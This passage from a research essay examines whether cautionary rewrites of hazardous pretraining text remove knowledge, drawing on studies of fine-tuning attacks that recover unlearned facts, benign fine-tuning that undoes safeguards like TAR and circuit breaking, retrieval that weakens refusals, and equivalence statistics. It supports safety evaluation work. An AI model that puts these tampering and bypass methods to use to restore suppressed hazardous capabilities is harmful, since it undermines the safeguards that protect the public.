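where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so the test estimates it. The experimenter randomly splits the supposedly removed facts into an attack set and a test set, fine-tunes the model on the attack set, and asks it about the test set. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others. If the model then does well on the test set, the answers must already have been in its weights. The attack works because an unlearning method often trains a model to hide a whole group of facts, and fine-tuning the model to answer questions about some of them also makes it stop hiding the rest.

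Deeb and Roger used three unlearning methods to try to remove facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. Their question sets included one on the dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, fine-tuned the unlearned models on four parts and tested them on the fifth. The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same fine-tuning.

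That figure doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery of 36%. After correcting for guessing, a recovery of 88% would mean that 81% of the knowledge had survived.

To check the method, they invented birth years for made-up people whom the model had never seen. They fine-tuned the model on some of these people and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess is probably luck, because they tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result.

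The test also worked when a model was trained to hide individual facts. The model first learned the invented birth years, then was trained to forget some people's while remembering others'. Its accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them restored accuracy on the rest to 83%.

However, a low score after the attack doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack would probably fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments amounted to the same test, and it failed to bring out facts the model had memorised. A rise in the score is therefore much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than no rise is of missing knowledge.

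Recovery also depended on whether the model had learned the facts in pretraining or in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught the birth years by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods held recovery below 35%, roughly what complete removal would give. An experiment on rewriting should therefore plant its invented facts during pretraining, or it may make hidden knowledge look easier to destroy than it is.

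### The same test on invented minerals

Suppose experimenters invent 1,000 minerals and assign each a soaking time at random from the same four options. Each arm handles the pages about these minerals differently during pretraining. The experimenters then fine-tune every model on plain questions and answers about 800 of the minerals and test it on the other 200. They might find results like these illustrative numbers.

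| Fine-tuning steps | Originals | Deletion | Detail-removing cautionary rewrites | Faithful cautionary rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 61% | 25% | 26% | 45% |
| 50 | 62% | 26% | 25% | 55% |
| 200 | 62% | 25% | 25% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 25% | 26% | 59% |

The soaking times are random, so fine-tuning on 800 minerals can't have taught the faithful-rewrite model the times for the other 200. It must have learned them from the rewrites. Before the attack, rewriting seemed to leave $(33-25)/(60-25)$, or 23%, of the knowledge that deletion removes. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the figure is $(59-25)/(61-25)$, or 94%.

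The deletion arm serves as the experiment's never-taught model. If its score had climbed to 35%, that would have meant either that some pages had slipped past the filter or that the questions contained clues. In a real subject, facts are never fully independent, so a fine-tuning attack that teaches some virology facts also teaches background that helps with others. The rise in the deletion arm's score shows roughly how large that effect is. The detail-removing arm gives a second estimate, from a model that already knows the vocabulary.

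The test questions should use wording that appears in neither the rewrites nor the attack text. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) shows why. It compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never learned the facts. Many unlearned models matched the reference on the phrasings used during unlearning. On new paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was 2.82 nats lower on average than if they had never learned them, which means they found the facts far more probable. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

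### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Experimenters should also fine-tune each model on text unrelated to the hazard, such as encyclopedia articles. This attack, called benign fine-tuning, can't teach the missing facts. But if a model has only learned to be cautious about velmite, the attack may be enough to undo that caution.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found this weakness in two defences designed to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, a RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first suppresses a subject, then trains the model to keep it suppressed under simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model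 on harmless biology that the method was meant to preserve, and the model regained most of its WMDP-Bio score.

If fine-tuning a model on text that lacks the tested facts restores its performance on them, the model seems to have kept that knowledge all along. This holds only if the text really is free of those facts. Harmless biology papers could contain a few of the answers, so encyclopedia articles on other subjects make a better test.

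If benign fine-tuning has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it quickly undid circuit breaking and left the filtered models unchanged, but circuit breaking was a small change to a finished model. A model that read cautionary lessons throughout pretraining may have a habit of avoiding hazardous questions that is harder to remove. The held-out-facts test is more likely to overcome this habit because it trains the model to answer the kind of question it avoids.

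### How quickly a model relearns

An experimenter can also teach every model the missing facts and compare how quickly each one learns them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that this can reveal differences that ordinary questions miss. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

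They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The fast relearning therefore came from something left in the old weights that did not show in the matching outputs.

Fast relearning doesn't always mean the facts survived. A model trained on documents rewritten to remove details might learn a recipe faster than one trained without those documents, just because it already knows more of the background.

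In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) addressed this problem with 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In one condition, the model learned the fact. In another, it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together. In a third, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained the model on other invented facts until it had partly forgotten what it had learned, and then taught it the correct facts.

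Restoring a fact the model had once learned took about 18% less training than teaching it an entirely new one. Having seen a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage over having seen the words separately. So familiarity with the words can't explain the saving, which probably came from the link between Myrorak and zoridium. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion weights, which learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the size of the saving may be different for pretraining.

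In a rewriting experiment, the detail-removing arm can serve the same purpose as the separated words. If the faithful arm relearns faster than the detail-removing arm with the same cautionary frame, the details it kept are the likely reason. If both relearn equally fast and the deletion arm relearns more slowly, familiarity with the subject would explain the difference.

### Why one fixed budget misleads

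Many studies fine-tune every model for the same number of steps and compare the scores at the end. The result can depend almost entirely on the number of steps. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of previously learned facts was largest after about two weight updates and had nearly vanished by sixteen. Someone who tested only after sixteen would have concluded that earlier learning made no difference.

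Suppose experimenters now teach the models the soaking times of the 200 test minerals directly. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Fine-tuning steps | Deletion | Faithful cautionary rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 50 | 40% | 62% |
| 200 | 60% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 96% |

The gap is 22 points after 10 steps and 1 point after 1,000. The score before any attack can also mislead. In *DETER*, the largest model with a standard unlearning method did worse on medical questions than the one with active suppression, which suggested it had less medical knowledge. Yet it needed about a fourteenth as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model.

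Experimenters should therefore publish the whole recovery curve, with extra measurements early on, when the scores change fastest. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results as a "tamper resistance integral". A single number makes models easy to rank, but a model that resists briefly and then collapses can get the same score as one that declines slowly.

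*DETER* used a more useful summary, the number of tokens a model needs to match the unfiltered model. If the model trained on originals scores 60%, the deletion arm in the table catches up at 200 steps and the faithful arm somewhere between 10 and 50. Maiwald and colleagues tested their protein models only every few hundred steps, so they also report recovery as an interval. When a model never catches up, the result is "more than" the largest amount tried.

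Tokens can be converted into cost. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with $N$ weights and an attack of $D$ tokens need about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. For the 305 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights in *Deep Ignorance*, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$. Dividing by the speed of a chip and multiplying by its hourly price gives an amount in dollars. Prices change, so a study should report tokens and operations too.

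Every curve also needs a second curve that tracks general ability, because an attack that restores a recipe but ruins the model's ability to write sentences has achieved little. When Maiwald and colleagues restored a model's performance on viral proteins, its performance on other proteins became slightly worse.

### How evaluations overstate durability

A safeguard can look stronger than it is when it is tested only with weak attacks. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, then tried five attacks through the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%.

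| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, which is too little to teach a model hundreds of separate facts. For six of the eight methods, even a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Nearly all of this recovery must therefore have come from hidden knowledge. TAR was the exception, but its model struggled to write fluently, so its low score is hard to attribute to a lasting loss of knowledge.

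Qi and colleagues show how easily even a fine-tuning test can give a misleading result. They repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded against TAR in the original evaluation, changing only the random seed. Over five runs, each attack pushed the WMDP-Bio score above 60% at least once. Replacing the original training program with a standard one made the attacks more reliable.

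Some attacks on the TAR defence failed because TAR caused huge changes to the weights in the first few training steps, which seem to have damaged the model. When training started more gently, it went smoothly and the knowledge came back. TAR had relied at least partly on making one way of training unstable.

The format of the questions also affected the scores. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Without any fine-tuning, it scored above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

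### Rules for a fair attack

The arms in a rewriting experiment may respond differently to the same attack, so identical settings don't make a fair comparison. A learning rate that suits the deletion arm could be too low to remove a cautious habit from the rewriting arm's model, or high enough to damage that model. Experimenters should tune the attack separately for each arm, as *DETER* did for each model. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried several learning rates and, at each point in training, reported the one that recovered the most.

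The experimenters should use several kinds of attack, because adjusting all the weights can give different results from adjusting only a small added set. The original evaluation of TAR found that attacks using a small added set largely broke it. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a ready-made collection of nine tampering attacks, some harmful and some benign, and tests them on 21 open-weight models.

Each attack also needs to be run with several seeds. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise looked safer than a newer defence called BECON in a single run, where its harmfulness score was lower, but two more runs reversed the ranking.

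| Seed | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| Mean | 32.3 | 25.6 |

An average over many attacks can hide a failure, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. TAR's original evaluation counted 28 adversaries, but for biology, 20 of them were versions of the same attack with different settings. Experimenters should therefore report the result of the strongest attack on each arm alongside the average.

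Taking the strongest attack result biases the estimate upward, just as taking the best of several question frames does. Experimenters can correct this in the same way, by using some of the test minerals to choose the best attack and the rest to measure its result. Every arm should also get the same number of attempts.

Even then, the result holds only for the attacks tested. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a household safe, which may certify that the safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about rewriting should be just as specific about the attacker's text, training time and methods.

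### Is the attacker short of compute or text?

Compute is cheap for models of the size in these experiments. Maiwald and colleagues put one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack at about $50 in chip time, while a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the 10,000 steps at about $200. Either amount would be a small expense for anyone planning to build a weapon. As the post points out, an attack's cost is the cost per step times the number of steps. Each step costs more on a larger model, but nobody knows how many steps the largest models would need.

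O'Brien and colleagues argue that text may be harder to get, but they concede that nobody knows how the effort of collecting it relates to how well the attack works. If they are right, the arms should be judged by what an attacker can do without the missing text.

| What the attacker has | Deletion | Detail-removing rewrites | Faithful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery if the model was only being cautious |
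| Pages on related facts | Little recovery | Little recovery | Probably a lot of recovery |
| The missing pages | Recovery with enough training | The same, perhaps sooner | Recovery soonest |

These are predictions, and the middle row is the held-out-facts test. If text is scarce, a faithful rewrite could be far worse than deletion, because the developer has already supplied the text that the attacker lacks. If text is plentiful, all three models can recover the knowledge easily, and the choice between them matters much less. *DETER* and the protein study gave the attacker plenty of text on the missing subject. A rewriting experiment that did only this would test the case where the models are likely to differ least.

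To test how much an attacker depends on having more of the missing text, experimenters can provide a tenth, half or all of the missing pages and let the attacker train on them any number of times. If repeated training on a few pages works nearly as well as training on more pages, then a shortage of text isn't much of an obstacle.

A good objection to relying on scarcity is that the deleted pages came from the web, and many of them are still there. An attacker who wants one recipe might need only one page, not a collection that covers the whole subject. For velmite, that is the page with the nine hours and the 41 °C, and an attacker who has found it can paste it into the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

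## What changes when the model can read the hazardous text at question time?

If a user pastes the velmite page into the prompt, or a search tool fetches it, the model can read the soaking time there. It then matters much less whether the model's weights contain that fact. Deletion and rewriting might still differ, because they could leave a model with different amounts of the background it needs to understand the page.

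### Ignorance in the weights may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself keep the model from using that knowledge. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after the removal, and $x$ a question about the removed subject. If someone adds the right passage to the prompt, then

$$\hat{M}(\text{passage} + x) \approx M(x)$$

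Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to recognise zebras. A user can restore the concept of a tiger by writing that it is a big striped cat. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would get worse at recognising zebras.

The argument applies to deletion because it holds even if the model never trained on the unwanted text. But Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiment, and their tiger example is an easy case because one sentence can define a tiger. A model may need much more background to follow a long laboratory procedure.

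Search tools can easily supply the passage, and they can also weaken refusals. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five chat models access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, a Qwen model refused 96% of the time without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the web. A Llama model's refusals fell less, from 98% without search to 86% with Wikipedia and 88% with the web. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering restored some refusals, but often not all. Retrieved cautionary text doesn't seem to help much either. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that even safety-oriented documents raised compliance with harmful requests by 25% on average, compared with no search.

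These results concern propensity, so they don't show what the models could do with a hazardous document. But they mean that a passage in an open-book test may change a chat model's willingness to answer as well as the facts available to it, so the test can mix up these two effects. Testing base models or counting refusals separately avoids most of this problem, as it does with malicious questions.

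Some developers already include search when they assess a model trained on filtered data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to browse the web better because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' results on tests of biological risk.

### The open-book test in Deep Ignorance

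O'Brien and colleagues ran an open-book test on their own models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question about each of 1,000 abstracts from threat-related papers in the WMDP collection. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. They told Claude not to mention the paper in the question and to try not to make the correct answer the longest. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract.

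The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Deletion had kept the facts out of the weights but hardly affected the models' ability to read them in a prompt.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them do badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract. That makes sense because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that deletion removed. Casper and colleagues list protection against this kind of attack as an unsolved problem for open-weight models.

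The filtered models' open-book scores were still slightly below the unfiltered model's. In their post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best when it can combine the passage with what it already knows. This is more plausible because they prompted Claude to write questions that require "solid background knowledge", which conflicts with the aim of making the questions trivial for non-experts. Any questions that did need it would have put the filtered models at a disadvantage. However, the gap is small enough that it could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

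The model in the test also always gets the right abstract and nothing else, as if its search were perfect. In practice, whoever is searching has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers on the web, and that the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

### When a model can't use the passage

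Some kinds of training make a model fail to answer a question even when the answer is in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found this with unlearning in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They took two chat models that had learned facts about invented authors through fine-tuning, and applied six unlearning methods to make them forget some of those facts. Then they asked about the forgotten facts with the answer in the prompt. Three of the methods reduced the score of the smaller model, Gemma 2B, almost to zero. After one of these three, the model answered a question about an author's work by repeating a meaningless syllable.

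The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the models for using a forgotten fact when the prompt contained it. With three of the methods, this raised the average open-book score on Gemma from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1. Closed-book scores changed by only about 2 points.

A low open-book score is a sign of suppression, but a high one doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights. A model trained on cautionary rewrites could fail to recall the soaking time, read it easily from a page, and still have it stored. If that model improves clearly less when given a full passage than the model trained after deletion does, the warnings have probably taught it some avoidance. Fine-tuning might remove that avoidance, as it did with circuit breaking, so the avoidance needs testing before it is counted as protection for open weights.

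### What a rewrite may leave behind

A rewrite that drops every dangerous detail may still explain the background, such as what kind of stone velmite is and why juice affects it. Deletion may remove that background too, unless other pages cover it. A model trained on the rewrites could then make better use of an incomplete or difficult document than a model trained with the originals deleted, even though neither can answer the closed-book question.

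Several results suggest that background knowledge matters, though none of them comes from a rewriting experiment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a study of writing new facts into a finished model's weights, included questions that required combining two facts. The model answered 68% of them correctly when a search tool had to find both facts among 200,000 irrelevant passages. It answered 96% correctly when it had the facts in its weights and got one retrieved sentence, because the sentence supplied one step and the weights supplied the other. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026) compared kinds of text that can accompany a document in training. Text about prerequisites helped models more with drawing inferences, while text about the surrounding context helped more with recalling facts.

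Access to documents also doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion research. A search tool raised the score of Gemma 4, a fairly small model, from 34.7 to 48.5, which was still below the four best models. The much larger GPT-5.4 gained far less from searching, probably because it already knew more. But these models differ in general ability as well as knowledge, a complication that matched runs would remove.

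### Passages that reveal more and more

To test whether background knowledge matters, experimenters need passages that omit part of what the model needs to answer the question. Suppose the original velmite page also explained that the stone glows once juice has reached its middle, and the detail-removing rewrite kept this explanation but dropped the soaking time. The test question is "How long must a piece of velmite 18 mm thick soak before it will glow?", and the answer is nine hours.

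| Passage | Text | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no text) | The soaking time |
| Background only | Velmite glows once juice has reached the middle of the stone. | The soaking time |
| Part of the answer | Pear juice moves into velmite from every side at 1 mm an hour. | The fact that juice must reach the middle |
| Full answer | A piece of velmite 18 mm thick must soak for nine hours before it will glow. | Nothing |

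With the partial passage, a model that knows the background can work out that the juice has 9 mm to travel. A model that doesn't might assume the juice must cross the whole stone and choose "eighteen hours", which should be one of the options.

Every arm gets the same passages, in neutral wording. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Arm | None | Background only | Part of the answer | Full answer |
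|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60% | 63% | 84% | 96% |
| Deletion | 25% | 27% | 38% | 93% |
| Detail-removing cautionary rewrites | 25% | 27% | 58% | 94% |
| Faithful cautionary rewrites | 33% | 46% | 76% | 95% |

Detail-removing rewriting looks about as good as deletion when the model is given either no passage or one containing the full answer. But a partial passage adds 33 points after detail-removing rewriting and only 13 after deletion. The model didn't learn the hazardous details from the rewritten documents, but it learned enough background to help someone who already has some of those details.

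The background passage doesn't mention any soaking time, yet it adds 13 points in the faithful-rewrite arm and only 2 after deletion. The extra points probably come from soaking times already in the model's weights, which the passage helped it recall.

Each arm's gain should be measured from its own closed-book score, because a model can answer correctly without the passage. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted passages by whether they contained enough information to answer a question. Models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the passage was insufficient, and the paper suggests this was mostly because they already knew the answers. In other cases the passage filled a gap in the model's knowledge, which is the effect this test is meant to measure.

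A fifth passage could combine the background sentence with the partial one, so that it contains everything the model needs without stating the answer. If the deletion arm scores as well as the detail-removing arm on this passage, missing background explains the earlier gap. If it still scores lower, its model may be worse at reading technical text or at combining facts. *Sufficient Context* found that models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the passage has all the information.

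### Why easy passages hide the difference

In the invented results, every arm scores at least 93% when the passage states the full answer. Such a passage mainly tests reading, which all the models can do, so the scores are too close to the maximum to show real differences (a ceiling effect). The abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* had much the same problem, so the small gap there may understate how much the missing background matters.

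The ceiling also distorts comparisons of gains. The full answer adds 36 points in the originals arm and 68 after deletion, but that doesn't mean deletion made the model better at using documents. The model trained on the originals had only 40 points left to gain. Experimenters can correct for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

$$g = \frac{S_p - S_0}{100 - S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the percentage correct without a passage and $S_p$ is the percentage correct with one. The formula gives 90% for the model trained on the original documents and 91% for the model trained with them deleted, so the two models use the full passage about equally well.

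The correction can't recover differences that the ceiling has hidden, so the test also needs harder passages. For a proxy subject such as virology, experimenters could use a long section of a paper in which the answer takes two or three steps to work out, or split the necessary facts between two papers. They should try the partial passages on a capable model that has never seen the planted facts, to check that the passages don't give the answer away.

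Researchers could also let the models search for the text themselves. Each model would get the same search tool and the same large collection of documents, including a few pages about velmite. A model trained on rewrites that leave out the details may think to search for the method, while one trained with the documents deleted might not know there is anything to find. This test requires models that can use tools, and small models might fail it in every arm of the experiment.

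### Who controls the documents

For an open-weight model, a high open-book score is a weakness because the user controls the prompt and the developer can't screen it. If the user already has the hazardous document, the model probably helps most when that document is difficult or incomplete. The 20-point difference on the partial passage in the invented results would therefore count against rewrites that remove details.

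If the provider keeps the weights private, the same ability can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the hazardous documents and keep them in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. A biologist with approved access would get detailed help. Other users could still try a jailbreak, but the model itself would have little hazardous knowledge to reveal. The background knowledge left by rewriting would be an advantage here, because it could help the model use the database.

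Shilov and colleagues propose a different method for the same purpose, which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model. One training run then produces two models, and a provider could give trusted users the one that still has the knowledge. This might serve experts better than a database, since documents don't fully replace what a model has learned. But anyone who stole that model's weights would have the knowledge too.

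Restricting the database doesn't stop an untrusted user from pasting in a document from elsewhere. The provider would also have to screen prompts and search results, which is why Shumailov and colleagues conclude that removing knowledge can't replace content filters. They also expect filters to be imperfect, partly because the same text can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. A provider with a perfect filter would have little need for deletion or rewriting, but when a filter fails, missing knowledge still limits what a user can get from the model, unless the user already has the document.

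## How large must the experiment be, and what would count as equal?

A model trained on rewrites and one trained after deletion will almost never get exactly the same score, even if the two methods work equally well. Experimenters therefore have to decide how large a difference they will ignore, then make the experiment large enough to rule out anything bigger. With models and questions like those in *Deep Ignorance*, that would take several training runs per arm and thousands more questions than WMDP-Bio contains.

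### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant result isn't evidence that two methods are equal, because an experiment that is too small will often give a non-significant result even when the methods differ.

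Suppose the deletion arm scores 34% on the 868 questions of the robust set and the rewriting arm scores 37%. If we treat the two models as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points, which includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But deletion lowered the score by only about 9 points in *Deep Ignorance*, so rewriting might have left none of the knowledge that deletion removes, or more than 80% of it. With only 100 questions, a result of "no significant difference" would be even more likely.

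The guide recommends that experimenters declare a margin before the experiment, meaning the largest gap they would still call "the same". In a *non-inferiority test*, they conclude that rewriting is as good as deletion only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin. An *equivalence test* also requires the interval to lie above minus the margin, so that neither method can be much better than the other.

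The main question needs only a non-inferiority test, since nobody would object if rewriting left less hazardous knowledge than deletion. An equivalence test suits the checks on unrelated knowledge, where a gap in either direction would suggest that something else differs between the arms. Maiwald and colleagues used one in their protein study. Filtering out viral proteins changed the models' loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats, and the test placed this change within a margin of ±0.02 nats. In the model with 650 million weights, filtering had left a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on the groups of viral proteins that the researchers used to measure recovery. The margin was about a twentieth of this intended effect, which seems strict enough. However, the test's sample is 3,000 proteins, so it doesn't cover how much the loss would vary if the models were retrained.

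A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested twelve models on a set of puzzles in English and Korean. Using a margin of 10 points, it found all twelve equally good in both languages, even though four had a statistically significant difference, of up to 4.8 points.

Whether two results count as equal can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. Someone who sets the margin after seeing results like these can pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

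### How many questions would it take?

A natural way to set the margin is to require rewriting to achieve most of what deletion achieves. Suppose the experimenters ask for 80%. With $U$, $D$ and $R$ as the scores after training on the originals, after deletion and after rewriting, rewriting passes if

$$R - D < 0.2\,(U - D)$$

Deletion lowered the multiple-choice score by about 9 points, so the margin is 1.8 points. That is smaller than the standard error of 2.3 points, so 868 questions are too few to show whether the effects of deletion and rewriting differ by less than the margin.

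The number of questions $n$ depends on the margin $\Delta$, the score $p$ that both arms should get if rewriting works, and two constants:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a bad method to 5%. The 0.842 gives the experiment 80% *power*, an 80% chance of passing a method that really is as good. With $p = 0.34$ and $\Delta = 0.018$, the experiment needs about 8,600 questions, but this number changes greatly with the margin.

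| Share of deletion's effect required | Margin | Questions, models treated as independent | Questions, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 points | 1,400 | 700 |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 34,000 | 17,000 |

These figures apply if rewriting is exactly as good as deletion. If rewriting is worse by half the margin, which should still count as a pass, the experiment needs four times as many questions.

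The last column is for a paired comparison, in which experimenters compare the two arms question by question. Both arms answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so pairing cancels some of the random variation from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. It may help less here, because two models that are mostly guessing have less in common. Experimenters can check this before training anything by comparing the answers of two filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

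Asking about each fact in several frames doesn't multiply the number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. In a rewriting experiment, all the questions about one flagged page form a group, because a single rewrite determines which of the page's facts survive.

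Scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer may also reduce the number of questions needed. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scoring answers as right or wrong instead triples the variance. Under the same assumption, and with a correlation of 0.5 between the two arms, about 1,600 questions would be enough for a margin of 1.8 points.

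But the margin would probably have to shrink too, because deletion may change probabilities much less than it changes accuracy. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion weights each that differed only in their random starting weights. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, the models' average accuracy was 14.7 points above chance, while the average probability of the correct answer was only 1.8 points above chance.

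Madaan and colleagues recommend probability scores because they vary so little between runs. Their measure divides the average score by the spread between runs, but guessing alone would produce much of that average. Subtracting chance first makes the advantage much less clear. On ARC-C, the probability score exceeded chance by 26 times its spread, compared with 17 times for accuracy. On the cloze version of MMLU, it exceeded chance by 50 times its spread, compared with 101 times for accuracy. Probability scores may or may not reduce the number of questions an experiment needs, so experimenters should run a pilot to choose the score.

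### Why one training run per arm isn't enough

The calculation so far treats each trained model as fixed. But a number called the seed determines the model's starting weights and often the order of the data, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. With only one run per method, a gap between the two models could come from the seeds alone.

Across Madaan and colleagues' ten models, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.80 points on ARC-C, 0.57 on ordinary MMLU and 0.22 on cloze MMLU. Some of this variation comes from individual answers flipping at random, which matters less as the number of questions grows. MMLU has twelve times as many questions as ARC-C, which would be enough to explain the drop from 0.80 on ARC-C to 0.22 on cloze MMLU. But random flips across MMLU's 14,042 questions could produce a spread of at most 0.37 points, so the 0.57 on the ordinary version means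 that many answers moved together. Adding questions can't remove this shared variation. This is another reason to include a cloze test, especially for models that score close to chance.

If the spread between seeds is $s$ and each arm has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages follows from

$$SE^2 = \frac{v}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{k}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the paired differences for a single question. With the 1.8-point margin, the number of paired questions needed is:

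| Spread between seeds | 1 run per arm | 3 runs per arm | 5 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 5,100 | 4,500 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 points | 93,000 | 6,300 | 5,300 |
| 0.8 points | No number is enough | 23,000 | 8,400 |

The table slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts some random flips twice, but it also slightly understates it because three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Three to five runs per arm still seems a sensible minimum.

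Recent studies find spreads in about this range. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained 36 models from scratch to compare ways of selecting data, using three seeds per setting, and found standard deviations of up to 0.66 points. Keeping the data in the same order doesn't remove this variation. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and benchmark scores still varied substantially depending on the starting weights.

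It may help to give every arm the same seeds and compare runs with matching seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from a short first stage of training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score varied by 0.5 points, but the gain from the extra stage varied by only 0.2. But on a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so matching doesn't always help.

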